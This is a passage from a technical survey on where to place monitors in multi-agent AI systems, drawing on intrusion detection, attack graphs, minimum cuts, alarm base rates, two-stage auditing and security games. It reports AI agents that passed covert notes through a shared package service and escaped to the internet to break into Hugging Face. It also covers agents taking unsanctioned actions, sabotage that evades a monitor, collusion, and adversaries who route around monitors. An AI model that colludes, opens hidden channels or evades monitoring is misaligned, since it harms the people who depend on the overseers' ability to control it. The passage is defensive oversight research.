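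Early faults are the hardest to trace. In the Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues located 52% of the faults in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, where most of that system's failures began. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until many steps later. This is a reason to watch the early stages directly, even if a monitor at the end would detect the same faults.

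People also disagree about what counts as the source. Suppose that Coder makes an error and Reviewer fails to catch it. Under Who&When's definition, the source is Coder's error, because that is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame Reviewer, because the run was still recoverable until then. The alarms are the same under either definition, so the overseer has to decide how to interpret them. Even under a single definition, the experts who marked Chen and colleagues' runs had an agreement score of only 0.64 on which step was the source, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a test set that allows several views of the same failure.

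### The missing benchmark

Zhang and colleagues note that no benchmark exists for placing monitors in agent systems under a budget. AgentSoV counts its budget in stages and measures how often it finds the source of a fault. MESA counts channels and measures the share of successful attacks that enter through them, while BRA-Audit counts audit points and measures how well the system completes its task. Each used its own test systems, so nobody knows which would do best with the same number of monitors. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) comes close to being such a benchmark, but it compares monitors by how much misuse they detect at a given reading cost and doesn't vary where they are placed.

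Researchers could build such a benchmark from Chen and colleagues' records, at least for faults. The records include every agent's inputs and outputs, mark the source of each failure, and come with systems that can be rerun. Researchers could hide everything that monitors in a given placement would not have recorded, then measure how often the same tracing method still finds the source.

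## What does the placement of intrusion detectors in computer networks teach?

People who oversee AI agents have no benchmark for placing monitors, but operators of computer networks have faced a similar choice since research on intrusion detection began in about 1980. An intrusion detector is a program that reads records or traffic and raises an alarm when they look like an attack.

### Detectors on machines and on links

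A host-based detector runs on one machine and monitors activity there, such as logins, new processes and changes to files. A network-based detector monitors the traffic on a link between machines. It can cover many machines at once, but it can't read encrypted traffic or see activity that stays inside a machine. A host-based detector can do both, but an intruder who takes over the machine may be able to alter the detector's records or switch it off.

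A monitor on an agent resembles a host-based detector, and a monitor on a channel resembles a network-based one. But an agent also runs on a machine, which the overseer can monitor too. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) distinguishes application-level monitoring, which records prompts, messages and tool calls, from system-level monitoring, which records processes, file access and network connections. An attacker can fully control an agent while the usual measures of system health stay normal. A system-level alarm may show that Coder opened a strange connection, but not whether the cause was a customer's request, a planted instruction or a hallucination. To find out, the overseer needs records that link the two levels.

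### Boundaries, choke points and valuable assets

Security teams often put detectors at a network's boundary with the internet, which outside attacks have to cross. They also put them at choke points, where traffic from many machines comes together, and beside valuable assets such as databases, where a detector can detect attempts to reach the asset however the intruder got in. Each of these locations has a counterpart in a network of agents.

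| Computer network | Agent network | Six-agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Outside content and tool calls | Intake and Retrieval, plus any agent whose tools reach outside |
| Choke point | Orchestrator or message gateway | Planner, on four of the five routes |
| Beside a valuable asset | Agents with power to act | Release |

Noel and Jajodia point out in *Advanced Vulnerability Analysis and Intrusion Detection through Predictive Attack Graphs* that if detectors are only at the boundary, an attacker who gets past them can move through the internal network unobserved. The boundary of an agent network is also harder to draw than that of a computer network. If Coder downloads a software package, outside content enters at Coder, although none of the five routes begins there.

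An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others, is a natural choke point, but harmful content can mislead it as it can any other agent. A message gateway is an ordinary program that forwards the agents' messages and enforces fixed rules about who may write to whom. It can create a choke point where the network has none. If six agents all write to each other, they have 30 one-way channels, and one gateway can give the overseer access to all of them. The overseer can then start or stop reading any channel without changing the agents, though the gateway doesn't reduce the number of messages to read. But a fault in the gateway can cut off every monitor's access to messages at once.

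Official advice on agents favours broad recording. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries ask organisations to maintain visibility of their agents. According to the trade news site TechInformed, the guidance tells operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and to log changes of identity and privilege. Storing all this usually costs much less than having a model or a person read it, so an overseer can record widely and have monitors read live only at chosen points. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, argues that an agent that can move money or change records needs closer recording than one that summarises public documents.

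More specific US advice is still to come. The US standards agency NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists planned security controls for multi-agent systems. ("Super Intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) As of October 2026, the only outline on the page covered predictive AI.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows how an attacker could advance through a network one step at a time. Its nodes are the machines or privileges the attacker could gain, and its edges are the steps that software flaws and firewall rules allow.

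In a small example from Noel and Jajodia, a firewall lets outside traffic reach a web server but not the mail server behind it. A scan from outside finds nothing wrong with the mail server. The attack graph shows a two-step path, from outside to the web server and from there to the mail server. Release is like the mail server in that outside content can reach it only through other agents.

Listing every possible sequence of steps becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Noel and Jajodia avoid this by assuming that an attacker who gains control never loses it. The graph then only has to record which steps make others possible, so its size grows with the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially. For agents, this assumption is cautious because it may overestimate an attacker's control, since an agent misled during one task may begin the next with a clean context. It is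 more realistic for agents that keep a memory between tasks.

Noel and Jajodia then use the graph to place sensors. In a larger example, an attacker starts in a partner company's network and tries to reach a database server. The attack has five possible steps, here called A to E, and four devices could hold a sensor.

| Device | Steps a sensor there would see |
|---|---|
| Partner Internal | A, B, D |
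| Partner Border | A, D |
| Border | A, C, D |
| Internal | C, D, E |

The aim is to see every step with as few sensors as possible, which computer scientists call the set cover problem. Only Partner Internal sees B and only Internal sees E, so the network needs sensors on both, and together they see all five steps. The greedy algorithm would use three sensors if it broke the initial three-way tie by choosing Border, because it would still need the other two devices. Noel and Jajodia therefore favour devices that see steps few others can see. For n steps, they guarantee that the greedy algorithm needs at most about ln n times the smallest possible number of sensors, or 4.6 times for 100 steps. In practice it usually does much better.

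### The smallest set that meets every route

Seeing every step is a stricter goal than seeing at least one step on every path. In the database example, every path ends with either C or E. A sensor at Internal sees both, so that sensor alone would cover every path. The second sensor gives earlier warning and another chance to catch an attack that the first one misses.

A hitting set is a set of places that contains at least one place on every route. If the routes are all the paths from the entry points to the goal, a hitting set is also a cut, because removing its places would disconnect the entry points from the goal. The earlier problem of covering an arbitrary list of routes was NP-hard, but an overseer can find the smallest cut quickly without listing any routes. The network of 30 stages with two agents at each has more than a billion routes, yet the two agents at any one stage form a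 cut.

The smallest number of channels in a cut equals the largest number of routes that share no channel. This classic theorem gives a simple check on the answer. In the six-agent network, the routes Intake → Planner → Release and Retrieval → Coder → Reviewer → Release share no channel, so one monitor can't cover both. Each of the five routes uses one of the two channels into Release, so the smallest cut has two channels. Monitoring Coder → Reviewer instead of Reviewer → Release would give earlier warning but miss faults that begin in Reviewer. The fast method works when each monitor reads one channel. If one device can read several, as in Noel and Jajodia's example, the problem becomes hard again.

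Cuts can also measure how exposed a powerful component is. *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018) studies industrial systems in which actuators, such as valves, act on a physical process. An actuator's security index is the smallest number of components an attacker must control to misuse it without leaving a trace in any sensor reading. The exact index is NP-hard to compute and can change abruptly. In one example, it falls from infinity to 1 when one weak link between two parts of the system disappears. The paper therefore also defines a robust index, which can be computed from a smallest cut. Choosing sensors to raise the robust index is a submodular problem, so the greedy algorithm has a performance guarantee.

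Adding an ordinary sensor raises the exact index by at most one, because the attacker can take over that sensor too. Adding a protected sensor, whose readings the attacker can't change, can raise it by more. This is a reason to prevent agents from tampering with monitors and their records. Adding an actuator never raises the existing actuators' indices and may lower them. Similarly, giving a second agent the power to deploy software could make the six-agent network more reliable but easier to attack.

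### When the attacker can see the detectors

Real attack steps sometimes fail and detectors sometimes miss them, so *Synthesis of Proactive Sensor Placement In Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives each step a chance of success and each detector a chance of missing a step. In its example, an outside attacker tries to gain full control of a database server behind two other machines. Those two machines switch at random between operating systems, which changes the steps available to the attacker. The attacker knows the switching rule and where the ordinary detectors are, and plans to avoid those detectors.

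With one detector in each configuration of the network, the attack always succeeds, even if the detector never misses, because the attacker can take another step towards the goal. With two detectors that each miss 30% of the attacks they could detect, the success rate drops to 20.5%. Greedy selection fails here, as it did with the three monitors around Coder, because the first detector has no benefit on its own. An overseer who expects this kind of attacker should therefore find the smallest cut before setting the budget.

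When Li, Ma and colleagues replaced one of the two detectors with a hidden one, the success rate fell further, to 16.7%. Secrecy may explain only part of the improvement, because their model assumes that hidden detectors never miss. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't suspect they exist.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that agents send a million messages a day, ten of them malicious, and that monitors catch 99% of malicious messages and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. The monitors would raise about 10 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so about 0.1% of alarms would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 200 people working eight hours a day.

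In general, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of messages that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

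Overlooking p when judging an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies the calculation to a small office with a million log entries and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion affects ten entries. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless entries, 66% of alarms are real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. Citing research on power stations and paper mills, Axelsson suggests that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. He found no such experiments in computer security.

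Adding monitors makes false alarms more common. With twenty independent monitors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, 18% of harmless tasks set off at least one. A slower second check can filter out these alarms, but good placement can prevent many of them.

Suppose only 20,000 of the million messages go to Release, and all ten malicious ones must reach it to do harm. Monitors with the same accuracy on Release's incoming channels would raise about 200 false alarms, and nearly 5% of all alarms would be real. The overseer can look for such places by weighting each channel by its number of harmless messages, then finding the cut with the lowest total weight. If Coder sends Reviewer three drafts for every one that Reviewer passes on, a monitor on the Coder-to-Reviewer channel will raise three times as many false alarms as one on the Reviewer-to-Release channel.

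Some kinds of work have a much higher base rate. In the cyber tests described in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If a monitor judging whole runs caught 99% of those runs and raised false alarms on 1% of the others, about 90% of its alarms would be correct. Decoys are also useful because honest agents have no reason to touch them, so almost any contact deserves attention.

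Noel and Jajodia suggest using the attack graph to prioritize the remaining alarms. An alarm on a known path to a critical asset ranks above one elsewhere, and an alarm one step from the asset ranks above one five steps away.

### An unplanned channel

A cut protects the network only if the graph includes every channel. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, and the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left notes for each other in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They later exploited flaws in the same service to reach the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goli cites an independent investigation which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than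 70,000 messages and files.

The agents officially had no channels to each other, but the package service connected them all. Any store that one agent can write to and another can read is a channel. If Retrieval could write to a folder that Release reads, harmful content could pass through it and bypass both monitors on the channels into Release. The smallest cut would then have three members.

The incident also shows that an alarm's value depends on how people respond to it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the agents' use of the service, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A better-placed detector would not have changed that decision. Another alert followed when the service failed in early July. Staff closed the known weaknesses,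 and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests after another alert on 19 July.

OpenAI is now adding network gateways, independent firewalls, sensors on host machines and decoys that act as tripwires. It is also extending chain-of-thought monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight.

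On 28 July 2026, a boundary detector at AISI flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. But the agents had begun taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July. Much of their traffic probably looked normal because they had permission to use the internet. The institute also had no monitor designed to follow the tests as they ran.

### What does not carry over

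Many intrusion detectors look for signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. Malicious code usually stops working if someone rewrites it at random, but a false claim or harmful instruction can survive many rewordings. Planner may condense a planted paragraph into one line of its plan, and by the time the instruction reaches Release, it may look like any other. Monitors near the boundary read the original wording, an advantage that the smallest cut doesn't take into account.

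Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, can catch new wording. But Axelsson notes that an attacker can gradually teach such a detector to accept bad behaviour as normal. As another remedy, Goli recommends recording the source of each important input and which agent used it. A monitor at Release could then check whether an instruction to deploy a change originally came from a customer's request or from a web page.

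Agent networks also change faster than office networks. The technical publisher InformIT warns that an attack graph must keep up with changes to the network. In an office, that may mean updating the graph whenever equipment changes, but an agent can gain a tool or create another agent mid-task. The smallest cut is quick to compute, so a gateway could recompute it before opening each new channel and keep the channel closed until a monitor is in place. Goli also advises recording the permissions in force when each action occurs, since a list made at deployment may be out of date.

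Finally, harm can begin with an authorized agent. Budzyn and colleagues describe an agent that the operator approved and a later update made harmful, and another that misunderstands a harmless request and passes an unsafe task to an agent with more privileges. In both cases, the credentials are valid and no intruder has to cross the boundary.

A route can therefore start at any agent, including Release. A monitor on Release's tool calls would catch a fault that begins at Release, which monitors on channels miss. Every other route also passes through those calls, so this one monitor is enough, provided it can block the deployment.

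## How much should each monitor read, and should it read agents together?

A monitor on Release's tool calls covers every deployment, but a harmful deployment can look just like a harmless one. To tell them apart, the monitor may also have to read what the customer asked for, what Coder wrote and what Reviewer checked. The overseer can run fewer monitors if each one reads more.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares a monitor that reads each message once with one that rereads the whole history before every judgement. The number of tokens the second monitor reads grows with the square of the number of messages. Suppose an agent sends 50 messages of 200 tokens each. Reading each message once takes 10,000 tokens, while rereading the history every time takes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 255,000. With that many tokens, the overseer could reread one agent's history at every message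 or read 25 agents' messages once each. But a monitor that reads each message on its own won't notice that Coder has skipped a test it promised ten messages ago.

### A cheap filter and an expensive auditor

Two-stage monitoring is a compromise in which a cheap filter reads everything and an expensive auditor reads only what the filter selects. If the filter costs c₁ per step, the auditor costs c₂, and the filter passes on a share α of the steps, the average cost per step is c₁ + αc₂. On the test set of *StepShield* (2026), fixed rules settled 74.2% of agents' steps and passed the other 25.8% to a language model. The rules cost almost nothing to run, so the total cost was about 74% lower than if the language model had read every step.

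The filter also limits what the auditor can catch. If the filter selects 90% of harmful steps and the auditor recognises 90% of those, together they catch 81%. A better auditor can't catch the harmful steps that the filter missed.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that checks each action before the agent carries it out, starting with a rule-based filter. Some rules match a single risky action, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule matches, a language model reads the task and the agent's recent records, then rates the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious rating or three suspicious ones.

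Another language model improved the rules and the auditor's instructions by studying the system's mistakes on practice runs. The system kept a revision only if it raised

J = TPR − FPR − λC/C₀.

TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR the share of harmless runs flagged, C the tokens used per run, and C₀ the tokens used per run with the original rule. With λ at 0.1, halving token use from C₀ counted as much as flagging five more of every hundred harmful runs.

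The main test used 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them harmful:

| Actions audited | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Selected by the original rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Selected by the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The original rule selected nearly three times as many actions as the revised rules but caught half as many harmful runs. Some of the improvement may have come from the auditor's new instructions. Auditing every action caught ten harmful runs that the revised system missed. The filter had skipped the decisive action in five of them, and the auditor had read it but judged it too mildly in the other five.

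The detection rates also include cases in which the auditor gave no judgement. The model's provider refused some requests because the records contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm. Without these alarms, the revised system would have caught at least 55.6% of harmful runs, and full auditing at least 64.2%. An overseer who uses a commercial model as an auditor should check how often the provider refuses requests.

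Zhang and colleagues also simulated two multi-agent systems. In one, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent tried to get a data store destroyed. They ran each system ten times with an attack and ten times without. Two-stage monitoring and full auditing both flagged all 20 attacks at the harmful action and raised no false alarms, but two-stage monitoring used 82% fewer tokens in the first system and 86% fewer in the second.

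Most overseers would probably save less than this. The harmless runs contained no legitimate sensitive operations, so the filter selected only one action in the first system's harmless runs and none in the second's. In the six-agent network, every successful task ends in a deployment, which a sensible filter would always select. The test was also small, with ten attacks per system. A monitor that catches only three-quarters of attacks would catch all ten about 6% of the time.

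### Dividing a budget between two monitors

Many cheap monitors produce a score instead of a yes or no. A common example is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The overseer then has to decide which scores justify an immediate human review, which to ignore, and which to pass to a more expensive monitor. The aim is to maximise

P(review | harmful)

while keeping the average cost of a harmless message within a budget B:

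c₁ + c₂ P(second monitor reads | harmless) + c₃ P(review | harmless) ≤ B.

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of the probe, the second monitor and a human review. The budget counts only harmless messages because they make up nearly all the traffic.

Suppose the overseer has already decided which messages the second monitor will read. The rest of the budget goes to reviews, and the best messages to review are those with the highest likelihood ratio,

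ℓ(m) = P(m | harmful) / P(m | harmless),

where m stands for all the scores a message has received. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other rule catches more harmful cases at the same false-alarm rate. The overseer can repeat this calculation for different ranges of probe scores that trigger the second monitor, and keep the best result.

For example, suppose the probe's scores fall into three bands:

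| Probe score | Share of harmless messages | Share of harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 10% |
| Middle | 20% | 40% |
| High | 1% | 50% |

The budget is 1,000 units per 1,000 harmless messages. The probe uses almost none of it. The second monitor uses 1 unit per message and flags 90% of harmful messages and 15% of harmless ones, whatever their probe score. A human review uses 20 units.

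The best plan is to review every message with a high score, have the second monitor read those with middle scores, and review the ones it flags. For 1,000 harmless messages, that takes 10 reviews of high-scoring messages (200 units), 200 readings by the second monitor (200 units) and 30 reviews of messages it flags (600 units). It catches 50% + 0.9 × 40%, or 86%, of harmful messages. The likelihood ratio is 50 for high-scoring messages, 12 for middle-scoring messages that the second monitor flags, and below 0.25 for everything else.

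With the probe alone, the budget would cover 50 reviews, enough for all the high-scoring messages and a fifth of the middle-scoring ones, and would catch 58% of the harmful messages. With the second monitor alone, each harmless message would use 4 units of the budget on average, including reviews of false alarms, so the monitor could read only a quarter of the messages and would catch 22.5% of the harmful ones.

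Combining real monitors may help less because they often make the same mistakes. The overseer also has to estimate the likelihood ratios from past examples. With few examples, a higher score can get a lower estimated ratio by chance, so reviewers may read a message that scored 7 but skip one that scored 8. Smoothing the estimates makes this less likely.

### When a monitor does better with less

Reading more can also make a monitor less accurate. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026) tested language-model monitors in three environments where agents had to carry out sabotage while evading a monitor. The monitors often detected more of the sabotage when they saw less of the agents' reasoning and actions.

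The study's remedy is to have one monitor pick out the relevant excerpts and another score only those. On a set of programming tasks with GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor, this method's detection rate was 16.8 percentage points higher than the next-best method's. In other settings, it did about as well as the alternatives or better. Filtering helped more when the monitors had to score longer reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, so current monitors may gain less.

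This finding is compatible with OpenAI's result that monitors do better with access to the chain of thought, because a record can contain valuable evidence and still be too long for one monitor to judge well. (AgentSoV also improved when two agents' outputs were hidden, but probably because it modelled those agents badly.) The overseer should still keep the full record because the first monitor needs it to pick the excerpts, though the second monitor may do better with the excerpts alone.

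### Disagreements between agents

Some problems don't show up in any single agent's record. Suppose Planner believes the customer has cancelled a change, while Release believes it is due tonight. Each agent acts sensibly given what it believes, so a monitor that reads only one of them has nothing to flag. Deliberate coordination is another problem, studied in AI control, the field concerned with containing AI systems that may work against their operators. *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, 2026) found that as a coordinating group grows, monitors that read agents one at a time become less likely to catch any of its members.

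One monitor could read all six records, but together they would make a long text, which monitors handle badly. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) instead compares only which plan each agent is following. The agents were simulated helicopter pilots, which were ordinary programs and not language models. In one mission, three helicopters had to fly to a certain point, where a pair would land while the third, a scout, flew ahead. One of the pair failed to detect the point and flew on with the scout. None of the pilots noticed, but human observers quickly spot such failures because they can see that one helicopter has landed and its partner hasn't.

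When a monitor infers plans from behaviour, the same behaviour can fit more than one plan. A helicopter on the ground may be waiting for the scout or obeying an order to halt. Kaminka and Tambe first had the monitor choose the interpretation in which the team follows the fewest different plans. This never produces a false alarm, because if the agents agreed, the monitor would have found an interpretation in which they do. But it can miss real disagreements. Each of the three helicopters may or may not detect the point, which gives eight cases, six of them with a disagreement. When one of the two helicopters other than the scout monitored the rest of the team, it caught four of the six. Choosing the interpretation with the most plans caught all six, but raised false alarms in the other two cases. Kaminka and Tambe prove that no fixed rule based only on this measure of agreement lets a single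 monitor avoid both false alarms and missed disagreements.

Several monitors can avoid both if they watch the right agents. For any two plans, a key agent is one whose visible behaviour under one plan can't be mistaken for its behaviour under the other. The helicopters had four plans:

| Plan | The pair | The scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the point | fly | flies |
| Wait at the point | land | flies |
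| Halt on orders | land | lands |
| Join the scout | fly | lands |

Any two rows differ in at least one column, so any two plans have a key agent. Kaminka and Tambe prove that if all team members watch the key agents and assume as much agreement as possible, at least one member will detect any disagreement, and nobody will raise a false alarm. Suppose some members follow plan P and others plan Q. If the key agent follows P, its behaviour doesn't fit Q, so everyone following Q notices. If it follows Q, everyone following P notices. If it follows a third plan, its behaviour can't fit both P and Q, so the members following at least one of them notice. The pair behave alike, so everyone needs to watch only one of them and the scout.

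The guarantee holds only if the team has no subteams with separate joint plans and each monitor's list of possible explanations always includes the true plan. The agents also have to do the monitoring themselves, because the proof relies on each one knowing its own plan. The same guarantee doesn't extend to a single overseer who infers everyone's plans from outside. The method also detects only disagreement, so if all three helicopters miss the point, they still agree and none raises an alarm. In Kaminka and Tambe's preliminary count, at least 30% of reported failures involved a disagreement or a similar breakdown between teammates.

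Language-model agents improvise, so no list of their plans is likely to be complete. The overseer can still use key agents to decide what to compare. Coder may behave the same way whether the change is cancelled or due tonight, but Release behaves differently. The overseer could therefore detect the disagreement by comparing Planner's latest decision with Release's next action, without reading six full records.

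The overseer may also want an alarm about disagreement only if the disagreement lasts, because even a team that works well disagrees briefly when its plan changes. In simulated football matches, Kaminka and Tambe measured how long teammates took to agree on a new plan. One group of defenders took 57.5 time steps on average when they couldn't communicate and 6.8 when they could.

### Inferring the rest from a few messages

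An overseer can also learn about agents that have no monitor. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, followed a team of 11 agents that simulated a helicopter evacuation of civilians. Regular reports from every agent would have required about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run, and reporting only changes would have required about 2,000. The agents' normal work produced only about 100 messages, so the researchers built a system, OVERSEER, to infer the team's state from those.

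OVERSEER has a list of the team's plans, the order in which they can occur, and the subteam responsible for each. When one transport helicopter announces that it is starting transport operations, OVERSEER rates it more likely that the other transport helicopters have started too. It also rates it more likely that the escorts have begun their own task, because both tasks belong to the same stage of the mission. Silence is also evidence, because if the team usually announces a step and nobody has done so, the team has probably not reached it.

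The calculation is manageable because OVERSEER assumes that teammates follow the same joint plan. If each of 11 agents could follow any of 40 plans, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁷ combinations, but only 40 in which they all follow the same plan. With this simplification, OVERSEER performed about as well as human experts, but it can't represent a team whose members are following conflicting plans.

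In the six-agent network, a monitor that overhears a message from Reviewer to Release can infer, without watching Coder, that Coder has finished its draft. But Kaminka and colleagues assume that agents tell the truth and don't try to deceive the monitor. So although overhearing is a good way to follow a team's progress, it is poorly suited to checking an agent that may be compromised.

### Detecting collusion from several agents' activations

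Agents collude when they secretly work together towards an outcome that the operator hasn't approved. Their messages may not reveal this, so *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of collusion in the models' activations. A probe scores how closely each agent's activations resemble those of a colluding agent, and the monitor combines the scores for the whole group.

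How a monitor combines the agents' scores can change which group looks more suspicious. Suppose four honest agents score 1.5, 0.1, 0 and 0, while a group with two colluders scores 1.2, 1.2, 0 and 0. A monitor that uses only the highest score would rate the honest group as more suspicious. Subtracting the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two gives 0.8 for the honest group and 1.2 for the group with colluders. Another method measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, without using the scores.

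Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to steer the vote. They then tested the probes on blackjack games, where one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. On each of four open-weight models, the best method rated a colluding game as more suspicious than an honest one at least 99% of the time. Reading the conversation was much less useful. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

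The probes did worse on tasks such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. On one model, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. Results were also mixed when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, two agents sometimes approved each other's work even though a fault prevented them from checking it properly. The best method rated such rounds as more suspicious than honest ones 73% of the time, while three others did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether these agents had colluded or simply judged badly.

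A probe may also detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe trained the same way as the Oxford probes could not distinguish refusers from colluders. A probe trained with refusers as negative examples separated them perfectly, but after the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' context, it rated the colluder higher than the refuser only 61% of the time.

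Testing monitors after a committee has voted can also inflate the results. At that point, a rule that only looks for votes for the colluders' option is almost perfect, but it detects nothing before the vote, when a monitor meant to stop collusion has to work. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote, so a monitor that read only the public discussion had little evidence of collusion.

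Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and chosen freely whether to follow it. This probe partly detected the decision, but its best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even a probe that mainly detects instructions can help when the overseer can't see them, for instance when they came from a web page or when training has built the goal into the model. When the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents, the probe almost always ranked them above honest agents. But at its old threshold, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest runs, so the overseer would have to recalibrate it.

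Combining scores did little to improve detection in these tests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, using only the highest score caught 86% of attempts, while two methods that searched for a suspicious subgroup caught 76% and 85%. The subgroup search was more useful for identifying the agents involved. One version identified the exact set of colluders without being given their number, although it did so mostly by detecting which agents had received the instruction.

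Probes need access to activations, which an overseer doesn't have for closed models run by another company. They can also miss what is obvious in the text. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to recorded cases where agents openly agreed to collude, it did no better than chance. A simple classifier based on the words in the messages rated the colluding cases as more suspicious 89% of the time.

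## What is the best placement against an adversary who knows it?

Most of the methods so far assume that harm takes the same routes wherever the monitors are. An adversary who knows about the monitors can choose another route, as in the MESA tests on sparse networks. An overseer who expects such an adversary should judge a placement by what it catches after the adversary reacts.

### Three states of knowledge

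In game theory, this is a security game. The overseer chooses a placement, the adversary chooses a route, and the two choices determine what each player gains or loses. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Either player may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random, such as when the overseer randomizes the placement.

In a Nash game, neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. The players are in a Nash equilibrium if neither could do better by changing strategy alone. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the follower) observes it and responds. The overseer usually leads, because the monitors are in place before an attack begins.

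*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of Stackelberg game. In one, the adversary sees the placement, and in the other, the adversary knows the odds of each placement but not which one the overseer has drawn. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) also considers an adversary who knows nothing about the placement.

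The six-agent network shows how much the adversary's knowledge matters. Suppose the overseer has one monitor, which never misses, and can put it only on a channel.

| What the adversary knows | Best placement | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Planner → Release, every time | 100% |
| The odds, but not the draw | Planner → Release or Reviewer → Release, at even odds | 50% |
| The placement | Any | 0% |

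An adversary who doesn't know where the monitor is may assume it is equally likely to be on any of the seven channels. The safest routes are then the two shortest, from Intake or Retrieval through Planner to Release. Both use the channel from Planner to Release, so an overseer who expects this can put the monitor there and catch every attack. An adversary who learns of this placement can avoid that channel and escape detection.

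An adversary who can see the monitor always has a way around it, because no channel is on all five routes.

If the adversary knows only the odds of each placement, the overseer can toss a coin before each task and put the monitor on one of the two channels into Release. Every route uses exactly one of them, so the monitor catches half the attacks whichever route the adversary picks. The odds have to be even, because at 70 to 30 the adversary would use the less monitored channel and the overseer would catch only 30%. Choosing evenly among all seven channels catches even less. The shortest routes use two channels each, so the monitor would catch two attacks in seven, or 29%.

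No other strategy can guarantee catching more than half of the attacks. The routes Intake → Planner → Release and Retrieval → Coder → Reviewer → Release share no channel, so a monitor on any one channel covers at most one of them. If the adversary chooses between these routes with equal probability, the monitor catches at most half of the attacks on average.

The two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium. Without randomness there is no equilibrium, because the adversary would always move to an open route and the overseer would always move the monitor to follow. Lin and colleagues use a similar example to prove that an equilibrium in fixed placements need not exist. *A Game-theoretic Framework for Security-aware Sensor Placement Problem in Networked Control Systems* (Pirani, Nekouei and colleagues, 2018) finds the same problem when several sensors face several attacks, and solves a Stackelberg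 game instead.

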